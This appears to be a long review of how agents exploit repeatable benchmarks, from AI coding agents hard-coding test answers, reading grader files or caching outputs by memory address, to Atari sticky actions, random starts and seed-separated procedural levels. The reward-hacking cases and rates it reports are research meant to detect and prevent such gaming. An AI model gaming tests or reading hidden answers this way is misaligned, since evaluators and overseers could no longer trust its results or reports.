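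Researchers disagree about whether a speed-up is fake if the PyTorch version it is measured against is inefficient. In one task, the PyTorch version does a full matrix multiplication when it only needs to multiply each row by a number. Lange and colleagues list a kernel that avoids the extra work, for a 51-fold speed-up, as an example of cheating. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 64-fold speed-up on the same task as a success.

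For their own benchmark, robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues wrote new tasks and tested each kernel with several input sizes and several sets of starting values, which makes it harder to pass with a hard-coded answer. They also found that correct kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on input sizes that the system had not optimized for, while a kernel for a more complex task kept its advantage.

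### Old results under a familiar address

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write fast kernels, with the speed-up as the reward. During training, the model began writing programs that stored each output under the memory address of its input. When a later input had the same address, the program skipped the calculation and returned the stored output. Addresses repeat because the memory manager reuses blocks, which is also why answers survive in memory.

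Reusing a cached answer should fail, since the new input contains different numbers. Li and colleagues explain that it occasionally worked because the grader accepts small errors. If a grader tolerates an error of 0.01 and a task's outputs never differ by more than that, it will accept an old answer for a new input. Caching is therefore most likely to work on the tasks that Lange and colleagues flagged because their outputs barely change.

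Testing more inputs helps if the outputs vary at all. Suppose an old answer has a 99 percent chance of passing on each new input, independently of the others. It will pass five tests in a row about 95 percent of the time, but 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs and noted that earlier work used five.

They also told the model not to cache or reuse results. Whenever the reward jumped, a second language model inspected the code for cheating, using the three most similar known exploits as examples. The instruction alone might not have been enough, since METR found on one of its tasks that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect.

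Finally, Li and colleagues capped unusually large rewards so that a single program couldn't dominate training. According to Baronio and colleagues, this can happen when a model can't solve a task honestly, because its hacked kernels may then be the only ones that earn any reward. Their algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16 in one setup. If 15 attempts earn nothing and one earns something, that one reward is nearly four standard deviations above the group's average, however small it is. They were discussing kernels that simply called PyTorch, but the arithmetic is the same for any exploit.

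Li and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 18x from an early version, but this came from a timing loophole that 82 of the 250 programs exploited. Their final system averaged 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x. A few tasks had speed-ups as high as 120x, which pulled the mean well above the median. They don't give separate speed-ups for before and after they dealt with caching.

### Test cases that the agent can read

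Outside GPU programming, the simplest repeatable grader is a file of test cases. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and a file containing most of the tests and their expected answers. The agents could read and edit this file. The researchers hid the remaining tests, up to ten per problem.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, usually because the grader accepted only one of several correct answers. For one input, any positive whole number paired with 1 was correct, but the grader accepted only 20250126 and 1. An agent is very unlikely to give that answer without looking it up. The table shows how many problems each agent handled by hard-coding answers or reading them from the file.

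| Agent | Clear problems (of 145) | Ambiguous problems (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three hard-coded far more often when an honest solution was likely to fail.

Hidden tests should catch a program that only looks up stored answers, but agents often mixed stored answers with a real algorithm. Of Codex's four hard-coded solutions to ambiguous problems, three failed at least one hidden test and one passed them all. Claude Code solved some small inputs properly and guessed a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. Three of its shortcut solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the tests were poorly spread over the possible inputs. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code detected cheating better than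 hidden tests did.

*Reward hacking* can also involve finding answers stored far from the grader. If a test stays the same for long enough, the test and its solutions tend to end up online. A 2025 background page from NIST, the US standards agency, describes several cases. Scale AI caught models searching the web for benchmark answers, and when Scale AI blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, some agents found information about later versions of the code in the project's history.

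NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or knew it was doing something wrong. The softmax kernel is a problem by that standard, even though its output is correct, because the test doesn't measure what its designers meant it to measure.

### Keeping the luckiest run

An agent can raise its score without reading any seeds, by trying many and keeping the best result. Suppose it must train a small model that will be scored on a fixed test, and scores across training seeds average 70 with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent trains with 20 seeds and submits the model with the highest test score, it can expect about 73.7, although its method hasn't improved. Some of the gain may be real, since some seeds produce better models. Testing the submitted model on new examples would show how much of the gain was luck.

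GPU timings raise the same problem, because the same kernel takes slightly different times on different runs. A search that keeps the fastest of thousands of measurements tends to keep the luckiest ones. Li and colleagues saw occasional large speed-ups that weren't real, even after measuring each kernel for 30 minutes. When a speed-up exceeded 3x or was more than twice the previous best, they therefore repeated the measurement on another GPU and accepted the speed-up only if the two results differed by less than 10 percent. This check filters out lucky timings, but it doesn't detect a program that returns cached results, because that program will be just as fast on the second GPU.

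### How often agents exploit repeatability

Researchers have measured how often language model agents hack their rewards, but most of the exploits they count do not involve seeds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

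The most common exploit was to skip steps by forging the files those steps should have produced. Of Thaman's categories, special-casing is the closest to seed exploits. It includes hard-coding answers for known test cases, and was among the main exploits for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stored answers also appear in the category for leaked information. In one run, o3 had to extract certain IDs from a 50 MB log. It found the grader's file of correct IDs and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight.

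Thaman then tried four protections, separately and together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or one-time codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Grader isolated from the agent | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Making each run different helped least. Randomizing a file's name does little to stop an agent that can list the files in a folder, and a new seed changes the answer but not where the grader stores it.

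Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games. In single-player games such as Wordle, they hid a file containing the solution. Each trial lasted up to three games. The 12 models tested read the file in 12.7 percent of trials on average, ranging from 0 percent for three models to 56.3 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Once a model had read the solution file, it almost always did so again. These models had learned a method that works for any word, unlike an Atari agent's memorized list of actions, which fails when the game changes.

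The average across all four kinds of planted exploit was 17.2 percent. Roth and colleagues put an exploit in every game and counted merely opening a forbidden file as a hack, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary tasks.

METR measured hacking on tasks without planted exploits. o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Across RE-Bench as a whole, hacking was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder. Most of METR's other examples involve changing the grader rather than exploiting something that repeats.

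Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models could hack 323 of them (16 percent) from the task description alone, without seeing the grader. That figure is a share of tasks, not runs, and includes every kind of weak grader. Roth and colleagues cite another 2026 audit, by Berkeley researchers, which found that hacking alone could produce near-perfect scores on some major benchmarks.

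There is good evidence that language model agents use stored answers and fixed test cases, but little evidence that they find a seed and regenerate the test from it, as in the sorting example. This could be because an agent that can read the grader's seed can often read the expected answers too, which is easier than regenerating the test.

The low number of reported cases is weak evidence that seed exploits are rare, because the studies would have had trouble detecting them. The agents in Roth and colleagues' games could read and write files but not run programs, so a seed would have been almost useless to them. Thaman's agents could run programs, and the benchmark generated each task from a seed, but its automatic checks test mainly for forbidden file access, altered files and missing steps. An agent that regenerated the data with its own code might not trigger any of them. Gabor and colleagues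 used fixed test files, so there was no seed to find.

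## Randomized starts and sticky actions

An agent can memorize an Atari game without opening a file, so isolating a grader or randomizing its file names does not prevent this. Researchers have instead added randomness to the games themselves, through random starts or sticky actions. A random start changes only the state in which an episode begins. Sticky actions work throughout the episode by sometimes sending the game the agent's previous action in place of its new one. In the formula s' = f(s, a, u) from the first section, a random start varies the first s, while sticky actions use u to change a before the game receives it.

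### Waiting before the first move

The simplest random start is the no-op start, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, traces the usual version to the 2015 DQN paper, where the number of steps is drawn uniformly from 0 to 30. Most Atari software still does this by default. An early version of the ALE offered waits of 0 to 499 steps. If each step lasts one frame, the longest wait is half a second in the DQN version and a little over eight seconds in the early ALE version.

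Enemies move and counters advance while the agent waits, so a single list of actions no longer works in every episode. The main appeal of this method is that the agent keeps full control once it starts to play.

However, a range of 0 to 30 no-ops allows only 31 starts, and the game is still deterministic after each one, so each start has its own best list of actions. The Brute would grow a separate branch of its tree for each start it can tell apart. Its roughly 2,800 training episodes would include about 90 from each of the 31 starts, which slows the search but doesn't prevent it from working. With 500 starts, it would get fewer than six episodes from each, which is a much more serious obstacle. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-op starts, which they list as a drawback, but they don't give scores.

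The delay may not change much. In the Q*bert experiments described earlier, nine of twelve tests produced the same score in all 30 episodes despite random no-ops. According to the Farama Foundation, a few games, including Breakout and Bowling, stay frozen until the player presses a button, so waiting at the start can make a difference only if some hidden counter is running.

Machado and colleagues state that no-op starts have no effect in Freeway, but they don't explain why. Freeway isn't on the Farama Foundation's list of games with a frozen opening screen, so that probably isn't the reason. Half a second of extra traffic may hardly matter over a whole episode of crossing the road. Longer waits probably do matter. When Hausknecht and Stone used the 0-to-499 option, the scores of an agent that memorizes actions changed in Freeway and every other game the ALE then supported except Pitfall,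 where it scored zero either way.

### Starting from a person's game

A tester can also record a person playing, save the game at various points, and start each of the agent's episodes from one of those saves. Machado and colleagues credit this method to a 2015 paper by Nair and colleagues. Starting from these saves puts the agent in much more varied situations than a short wait does, including some it would never have reached by itself.

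Starting agents from saved moments in a person's game makes their scores harder to interpret. A full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but if the person had already won eight of them, the agent can win only the other 13. The choice of which moments to save can also favor one kind of agent over another.

Human starts share the main weakness of no-op starts. If the tester draws from a fixed set of saved games, an agent that trains on the same set can learn a list of actions for each game. Even SMACv2, which randomizes armies to create far too many starts to memorize, adds no new variation once a battle has begun.

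### Repeating the previous action

Sticky actions keep adding randomness until the episode ends. At each frame, the environment follows the rule

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς

A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

where a_t is the action the agent has asked for, A_t is the action the game actually receives, and ς is the stickiness, usually 0.25. If the agent has been moving left and now asks to move right, there is a 25 percent chance that the game receives "left" for one more frame. On the next frame, the environment draws again.

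If the agent keeps selecting the new action, it takes effect exactly k frames late with probability ς^k(1 − ς). Machado and colleagues print this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, as (1 − ς)^k ς. At a stickiness of 0.25, their version would make an action three frames late on average, which contradicts their own rule. The table gives the correct probabilities for this stickiness.

| Delay | Probability |
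|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 frame | 18.8% |
| 2 frames | 4.7% |
| 3 frames | 1.2% |
| 4 frames or more | 0.4% |

At ς = 0.25, the average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame, about six milliseconds. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, and a new action misses that whole window only 0.4 percent of the time. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any lag.

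The environment makes the draw at every frame, so with a stickiness of 0.25 and four frames per decision, the agent completely loses one new action in 256 on average. If a programmer instead made one draw per decision and applied it to all four frames, the agent would lose a quarter of its new actions. Two experiments with the same reported stickiness of 0.25 could therefore differ this much.

Small delays are enough to ruin a memorized run because they have so many chances to occur. If a list changes action 100 times and each change has a 75 percent chance of landing on the right frame, the whole run keeps its exact timing with probability 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. On average, 25 of the changes will be late.

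Some late actions do no damage. If only ten of the 100 changes need perfect timing, the run survives about 6 percent of the time. Sticky actions also have no effect while an agent holds the same action, because repeating it changes nothing. Hausknecht and Stone point out that a policy that always uses one action would be unaffected by this kind of noise. In a game where holding down one button scores well, an agent could still do well without looking at the screen.

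### Memorizing and noise-trained networks on 61 games

Hausknecht and Stone compared three kinds of randomness in 2015, using two sets of neural networks evolved by an algorithm called NEAT. One set evolved in fully deterministic games and was known to memorize action sequences. The other evolved with a 0.5 percent chance of a random action at each step, which lowered its scores in the deterministic games but made it more tolerant of noise. They argued that a good kind of randomness should lower the scores of the memorizing networks but not those of the noise-trained ones.

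They ran both sets on all 61 games with no-op starts of 0 to 499 steps, with random actions, and with random repeats of the last action. The random repeats were nearly the same as sticky actions, and Machado and colleagues treat them as equivalent.

The no-op starts disrupted the memorizing networks, but they also badly harmed the noise-trained ones, and Hausknecht and Stone concluded that this method might be too harsh. Random actions drastically reduced the memorizing networks' scores even at a rate of 0.5 percent, or about 90 random frames in a five-minute game. Random repeats did just as much damage to the memorizing networks and had very little effect on the noise-trained ones, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred random repeats.

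The comparison is unfair to no-op starts. The noise-trained networks had trained with random actions but always from the same start, so their trouble with unfamiliar starts isn't surprising. Networks trained with varied starts might have coped well. The case for repeats over random actions is stronger, because random repeats harmed these networks less even though they had evolved with random actions.

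Each setting was also evaluated only once per game, and the plots combine all 61 games into standardized scores. The results show how the methods compare overall, but not how much any of them matters in a particular game.

### The Brute with sticky actions

Machado and colleagues repeated their comparison of the Brute, Sarsa and DQN with a stickiness of 0.25. They helped the Brute by letting it estimate the probability of each outcome, since an action no longer always led to the same result. The setup was otherwise unchanged. Each cell shows the score without sticky actions, followed by the score with them.

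| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 percent of its score in Asterix and about 90 percent in Space Invaders, the two games it had led, and it came last in all five games. This is the best evidence that sticky actions work, because the Brute can score only by repeating what it did before.

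Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is reasonable for DQN, whose largest drop, 11 percent in Asterix, is smaller than the spread between its runs in the deterministic game. But it slightly understates the effect on Sarsa, whose scores fell 18 percent in Asterix and 19 percent in Space Invaders. With 24 runs each with and without sticky actions, chance is unlikely to explain either drop.

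Sarsa's losses may have come from some reliance on determinism, or the game may be harder when a quarter of new actions arrive late. We can't tell from the scores which is true, either for Sarsa or for any other agent whose score falls moderately when a tester turns on sticky actions. A slightly harder game couldn't explain the Brute's 96 percent loss, however, because DQN and Sarsa lost so little.

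### Whether the ranking of agents changes

Sticky actions can lower every agent's score without making a benchmark useless for comparing agents, as long as the better agent still scores higher. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, tested this while building a software package for Atari research. They trained DQN and Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow beat DQN either way, and the researchers made sticky actions the default in their package.

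The order of the algorithms may not always hold. In the table above, Sarsa scored slightly higher than DQN in Space Invaders without sticky actions and clearly lower with them, though the first gap is smaller than the spread between Sarsa's own runs. The order changed more in a Seaquest comparison included with Dopamine. The algorithm C51 led by a wide margin with its developers' published settings, but IQN led with Dopamine's defaults. Those defaults turn on sticky actions, but they also change when an episode ends and how much the agents explore, so sticky actions may not be the cause.

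If an agent leads because it memorized timing, a good fix should change the ranking by removing that lead, as happened with the Brute. But when two ordinary learning algorithms swap ranks, it is much harder to know which ranking to believe.

Results in the hardest games depend a lot on this choice. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) reviewed the best published Atari scores and left out work that had tested agents only with no-op starts, a method they call deprecated. In Pitfall, no earlier algorithm had averaged above zero with sticky actions, though some had scored points without them. These were different algorithms, so the contrast doesn't measure the effect of sticky actions, but a reader who ignored the protocol would get a very different idea of how well agents could play the game.

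*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) repeats its main experiments with sticky actions in both training and testing, and its agent still outperforms the human baseline. The paper presents this as a sign that the agent doesn't exploit determinism. More precisely, the result shows that the agent doesn't need determinism, since it was retrained with sticky actions.

### Random actions, frame skips and delays

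The form of the noise matters in games such as Q*bert, where the player loses a life after a single wrong hop at the edge of the pyramid. If the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one, the player can jump off even though the agent never chose such a move. At a rate of 5 percent, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second would get a random action about every 1.3 seconds.

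Sticky actions can only repeat an action the agent chose, so the agent can prepare for them. If it is hopping toward the edge and wants to stop there, it can switch to doing nothing before it lands. If it switches four frames early, the chance that the old action is still running when it lands is only 0.4 percent.

Under a random delay, switching early doesn't help as much. The environment keeps executing the old action until the delay has passed, even if the agent has chosen a new one. An agent that gets a long delay at the wrong moment goes over the edge.

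OpenAI's Gym, formerly the standard library of environments, used to skip frames at random by default, holding each action for two, three or four frames with equal probability. This is an effective way to disrupt a memorized list of actions because the timing errors add up. After 100 decisions, the game will typically be about eight frames ahead of or behind its average timing. With sticky actions, each decision still comes on schedule and only its effect is late.

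Machado and colleagues object to random frame skips for other reasons. The agent has to use frame skipping, and it can't respond to anything that happens while an action lasts. Its actions also take effect immediately, so its reaction time is perfect. Finally, many algorithms discount later rewards slightly at each decision, so if the time between decisions is random, the discount per second is random too.

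One practical advantage of random actions is that many learning algorithms already use them to explore. They remain common outside Atari. *MAGIC* (2026) uses them on corridor, one of the four StarCraft maps where blind policies had failed. Without random actions, its method scored 83.4 and MAPPO scored 54.8. The gap narrowed as random actions became more frequent. Too much noise can therefore hide the differences between agents that a benchmark is supposed to measure.

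Random actions can also change how agents rank against each other. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when each action had a 10 percent chance of being random, its baseline agent fell behind another agent, Director. The baseline may have depended on predictable outcomes, or random actions may just have been especially harmful to its performance.

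### Games that are noisy already

Some environments need no added noise because the game and the agent run as separate programs whose timing varies. *DSLE* (2026), which trains agents to fight bosses in the action game Dark Souls, tested this with ten trials that began from the same saved game and repeated the same cycle of attacking, moving and rolling for up to 200 steps. The player's health and the boss's health each matched across all ten trials until step 12. After that the fights diverged, and they ended between steps 134 and 200.

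Any developer could run this simple test, which helps show where memorization would work. An agent could memorize the boss's entrance, but it would have to watch the rest of the fight.

Timing noise makes it impossible to reproduce an episode exactly, and results may differ from one computer to another. Machado and colleagues add that the environment becomes deterministic again if communication between the agent and the game is fast enough. Faster hardware could therefore remove the randomness that a benchmark relies on.

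Hausknecht and Stone suggested that two-player games might be the best remedy in the end, because the other player would be a natural source of randomness. That works only if the opponent varies, and the scripted armies of StarCraft and the paddle in Pong do not vary enough.

### Lost control and a hidden action

Hausknecht and Stone concede that any randomness imposed from outside the game will lower the agent's performance. The original Atari console always responded to the joystick, so a score with sticky actions measures play on a slightly less responsive machine. Machado and colleagues wanted a method that would not make games harder or easier for agents that don't rely on determinism. Sticky actions nearly achieve this for DQN in five games, but the Farama Foundation's documentation warns that they can reduce performance and that comparisons should use the same setting.

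How much control an agent loses depends on the game. Each time it changes action, it loses an average of a third of a frame, or about 8 percent of a four-frame window. This is trivial in a game with slow movement, but when a game requires a button press on an exact frame, one attempt in four will fail however skilled the agent is.

The rule also makes the previous action part of the game's state. The agent has access to the action it chose but not to the one the game received, which may affect the next frame. Hausknecht and Stone saw no good solution, because reporting every changed action to the agent would complicate the ALE's interface, while leaving the changes unreported would withhold information that might be important.

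In practice, sticky actions hide little from the agent. With four frames per decision, the agent's last requested action has taken effect by the end of the window at least 99.6 percent of the time. The uncertainty is much larger if the agent chooses a new action at every frame, because the previous request may have failed 25 percent of the time. Castro argues that Atari agents never see the full state even without sticky actions, because they receive a few processed frames and not the console's memory.

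Sticky actions also complicate learning. Agents usually receive the last four processed frames together so that they can detect movement. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* notes that with sticky actions, the action the game is executing can change within one such stack. The agent then has to learn from frames without fully knowing which actions produced them.

### Only one kind of randomness

Sticky actions do nothing to the rest of the game. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, divide the uncertainty that an agent can face into five types:

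- Type 1: something corrupts the agent's actions.
- Type 2.1: random events happen whatever the agent does.
- Type 2.2: the rules of the environment change over time.
- Type 3.1: the agent sees everything it needs, but only as raw images that it must learn to interpret.
- Type 3.2: some of the necessary information is missing.

Sticky actions belong to the first type. An agent that has learned to handle delayed actions may never have encountered a random event or a hidden object.

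To test this, Barsainyan and colleagues modified four Atari games and trained DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn a world model of the game. Each trained for 100,000 steps with three seeds. The table gives their average scores in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks.

| Change to Breakout | Type | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 60.7 | 24.2 |
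| 30% of actions random | 1 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 25% of hits on blocks don't count | 2.1 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Ball mostly hidden after 300 steps | 2.2 | 14.9 | 20.5 |
| Ball mostly hidden throughout | 3.2 | 10.7 | 12.1 |

Every change lowered both agents' scores. DreamerV3's score in the ordinary game varied widely between seeds, by about 42 points either way, so it is uncertain how much its score fell. STORM's scores varied less.

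The table doesn't show how harmful sticky actions are. Barsainyan and colleagues list them as an example of the first type, but their experiment replaces actions with random ones. In Breakout, a random action is much more disruptive than a late one, since a move in the wrong direction can easily lose the ball. The rows also aren't comparable with each other, because there is no natural way to match a 30 percent chance of a random action with a partly hidden ball.

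In a modified version of Bank Heist, the agent DreamerV3 found a way around the added difficulty. The player robs banks in a series of mazelike cities, and the modification hid the city blocks in 75 percent of frames. DreamerV3 learned to stay near the city gates, rob whatever was close by, and leave for the next city. It averaged about 850 points, compared with 43 for STORM, which explored the cities more widely. Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3 had turned the game into a series of nearly deterministic tasks instead of learning to handle the uncertainty.

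In Gopher, a farmer fills in holes to protect a garden. The modified version, meant to make the game less exploitable, sometimes made the farmer's digging fail and canceled the reward for it. DreamerV3's average rose to about 11,000, and the spread between seeds was larger than the average. Barsainyan and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3 was exploiting a quirk in how their code canceled the rewards.

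They also checked whether the agents' world models had learned that the game was random. In a version of Bank Heist that occasionally moved the player to a different city, they repeated one action for 1,000 steps. The actual variance was about 300 higher than in the ordinary game, but the variance the models predicted rose by less than 0.02. Training in a random environment evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will expect randomness.

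Sticky actions also don't change how the Atari games' own random number generators work. In a game that steps its generator once per frame regardless of input, the number at frame 500 is the same in every episode, no matter how many actions were late. If that number always makes an enemy enter from the left, an agent can learn to be ready for it. A no-op start makes this harder, because the agent's first move no longer comes at a fixed frame. This may be one reason to use both methods together, and Castro notes that sticky actions are particularly good at preventing simple open-loop solutions when combined with no-op starts. Neither method changes a level's layout, so an agent can still memorize it.

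### Current defaults

The ALE's developers added random action repeats and removed the option for long no-op starts in version 0.5.0, released in June 2015, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. The current documentation strongly encourages researchers to keep the default stickiness of 0.25 and to report the value they use. The stated purpose is to separate research on finding good sequences of actions from research on robust control.

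The default settings depend on which version of a game a researcher loads. For example, ALE/Pong-v5 holds each action for four frames and has a stickiness of 0.25, while PongNoFrameskip-v4 leaves frame skipping to the user and has a stickiness of zero. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes a newer, faster interface that runs many copies of a game in parallel. That interface defaults to up to 30 no-ops and no sticky actions, which is essentially the older DQN protocol.

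These choices also affect users of Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* explains that the release moved the Atari games into the ALE's own project. Someone who switches an experiment from the v5 games to the parallel interface to save time could therefore turn sticky actions off without noticing. EnvPool's *Atari*, the documentation for another fast interface, also lists random no-ops as a standard feature.

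Published work is similarly divided over sticky actions. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses a stickiness of 0.25 in every experiment and argues that the field needs a common protocol. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) also uses sticky actions by default. It includes results without them for comparison with other work, but warns that these come from a single seed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* omits sticky actions from its main experiments and uses them only in an appendix.

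Sticky actions also depend on a seeded random number generator. In 2021, the ALE's developers fixed how the generator was initialized and announced that the platform was now fully deterministic, which makes experiments easier to reproduce. But if a program resets the generator to the same seed before every episode, actions will stick on the same frames each time, and a memorized list of actions will work again.

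## Training on many seeds and keeping test seeds apart

Sticky actions and random starts don't change a level's layout, so agents can still memorize it. Designers can prevent this by having the program build a different level for each episode, a technique game developers call procedural generation.

The code that builds the levels takes its random numbers from a PRNG, so each level is a function of its seed:

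level = G(seed)

where G is the level-building code. Seed 12 produces the same walls, enemies and coins every time. A training run that uses seeds 0 to 199 therefore gives the agent at most 200 levels to memorize, even if it plays millions of episodes.

### The gap between seen and unseen seeds

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the seed is the only source of noise in a simulator. To separate training from testing, researchers therefore have to separate the seeds. The paper measures how much an agent depends on its training levels by the generalization gap:

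gap = (average score on N training seeds) − (average score on M unseen seeds)

Murphy's tree from the first section shows how the gap can detect memorization. Going up leads to s2 or s3, and an agent that checks which one it reached before its second move always earns 30. Suppose the seed determines the branch and also gives the starting room a color unique to that seed. A memorizing agent learns which second move earns 30 for each color and never checks where it landed. It earns 30 on every training seed, but it hasn't learned a move for any new color, so on unseen seeds it guesses and averages 15. Its gap is 15, while the agent that checks has a gap of zero.

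Going from 10 training seeds to 100 doesn't help if the agent can memorize 100 colors. The gap between training and test performance closes only when memorizing another color becomes harder than learning to look. How many seeds that takes depends on the environment and the agent, and researchers have had to find out by experiment.

### Mazes with arbitrary rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in small grid mazes. Each maze contains two objects that add 1 point, two that subtract 1 point, and a key that adds 0.1 and ends the episode, so a perfect score is 2.1. The seed determines where everything is. The simplest version is an empty 9-by-9 room, and the two harder versions are 13-by-13 rooms with scattered blocks or tunnels.

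The researchers also tested how much an agent could memorize. In some training runs, they gave each object a 50 percent chance of having its reward reversed, and the seed determined which rewards were reversed in each maze. An object's appearance then gave no clue to its value, so an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. Rewards in the unseen mazes were never reversed. The table shows results for the empty room, averaged over the three agents that did best in training.

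| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: unseen | Arbitrary rewards: training | Arbitrary rewards: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every agent played its training mazes perfectly, so the training score does not show that the agent trained on ten mazes is useless in a new one.

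The tests with arbitrary rewards show that these networks can memorize about 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. Yet after training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, they scored 2.0 on unseen ones, so they had learned to play instead of just memorizing. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to a good match between network and task. Their convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so they tend to treat an object the same way wherever it is. Networks without this feature scored only 1.6 on unseen mazes. Larger convolutional networks memorized arbitrary rewards better and still did well on new mazes, so being able to memorize more doesn't by itself make an agent memorize.

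### Why sticky actions can miss memorization

The same study tested sticky actions, at the usual 25 percent probability, and random starts, which placed the agent on a random square. Training with either or both slightly improved scores on unseen mazes. But in the empty room, agents still learned arbitrary rewards almost perfectly. Using both made it harder for agents to memorize large numbers of mazes in the room with blocks, but barely changed training scores in the tunnels.

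The researchers also tried using randomness to detect memorization. They trained agents without it, then tested them on the same mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. Agents that had trained on only ten mazes still scored high in these tests, although they did badly on unseen mazes.

The Brute collapses under sticky actions because it stores a list of actions, and one late action can make every action after it wrong. The maze agents had instead learned something closer to a table that gives a direction for each square of each maze. A late action leaves such an agent one square off its route, but the table usually covers that square too. In one tunnel maze, sticky actions carried an agent a square too far up. The agent stepped back down and got a perfect score.

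When the same agent started from a distant square of the same maze, it wandered until time ran out. A random start can expose this kind of memorization if it puts the agent far enough from its usual route. It doesn't work on agents trained on many mazes with arbitrary rewards, because they can find their way around any maze and have memorized only which objects to take. The average scores are better evidence than these episodes, which the researchers picked by hand as illustrations. They also recommend separate test levels, even for environments that are already noisy.

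### Control tasks that need only a few seeds

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that agents need very few training seeds for some simple control tasks. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. The average score on unseen seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two and −53 after five. Training on 100 seeds raised it only to −50. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, about ten seeds were enough.

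In these tasks, the seed changes little except a starting position or a target. A throw that reaches one box is nearly right for a box beside it, so a few examples cover most of the possibilities. When the researchers put five boxes in Thrower and gave the agent a number that identified the right one, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds.

The gap between training and test performance also depends on the form of the observations. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, there was no gap when the agent received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but a clear one when it received images. In another task, the agent uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece until it could identify the digit. The gap remained even with 10,000 training pictures.

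### Thousands of levels in CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin on the far right. They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, with a new random seed for every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper one.

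| Training levels | Simple: training | Simple: unseen | Deeper: training | Deeper: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
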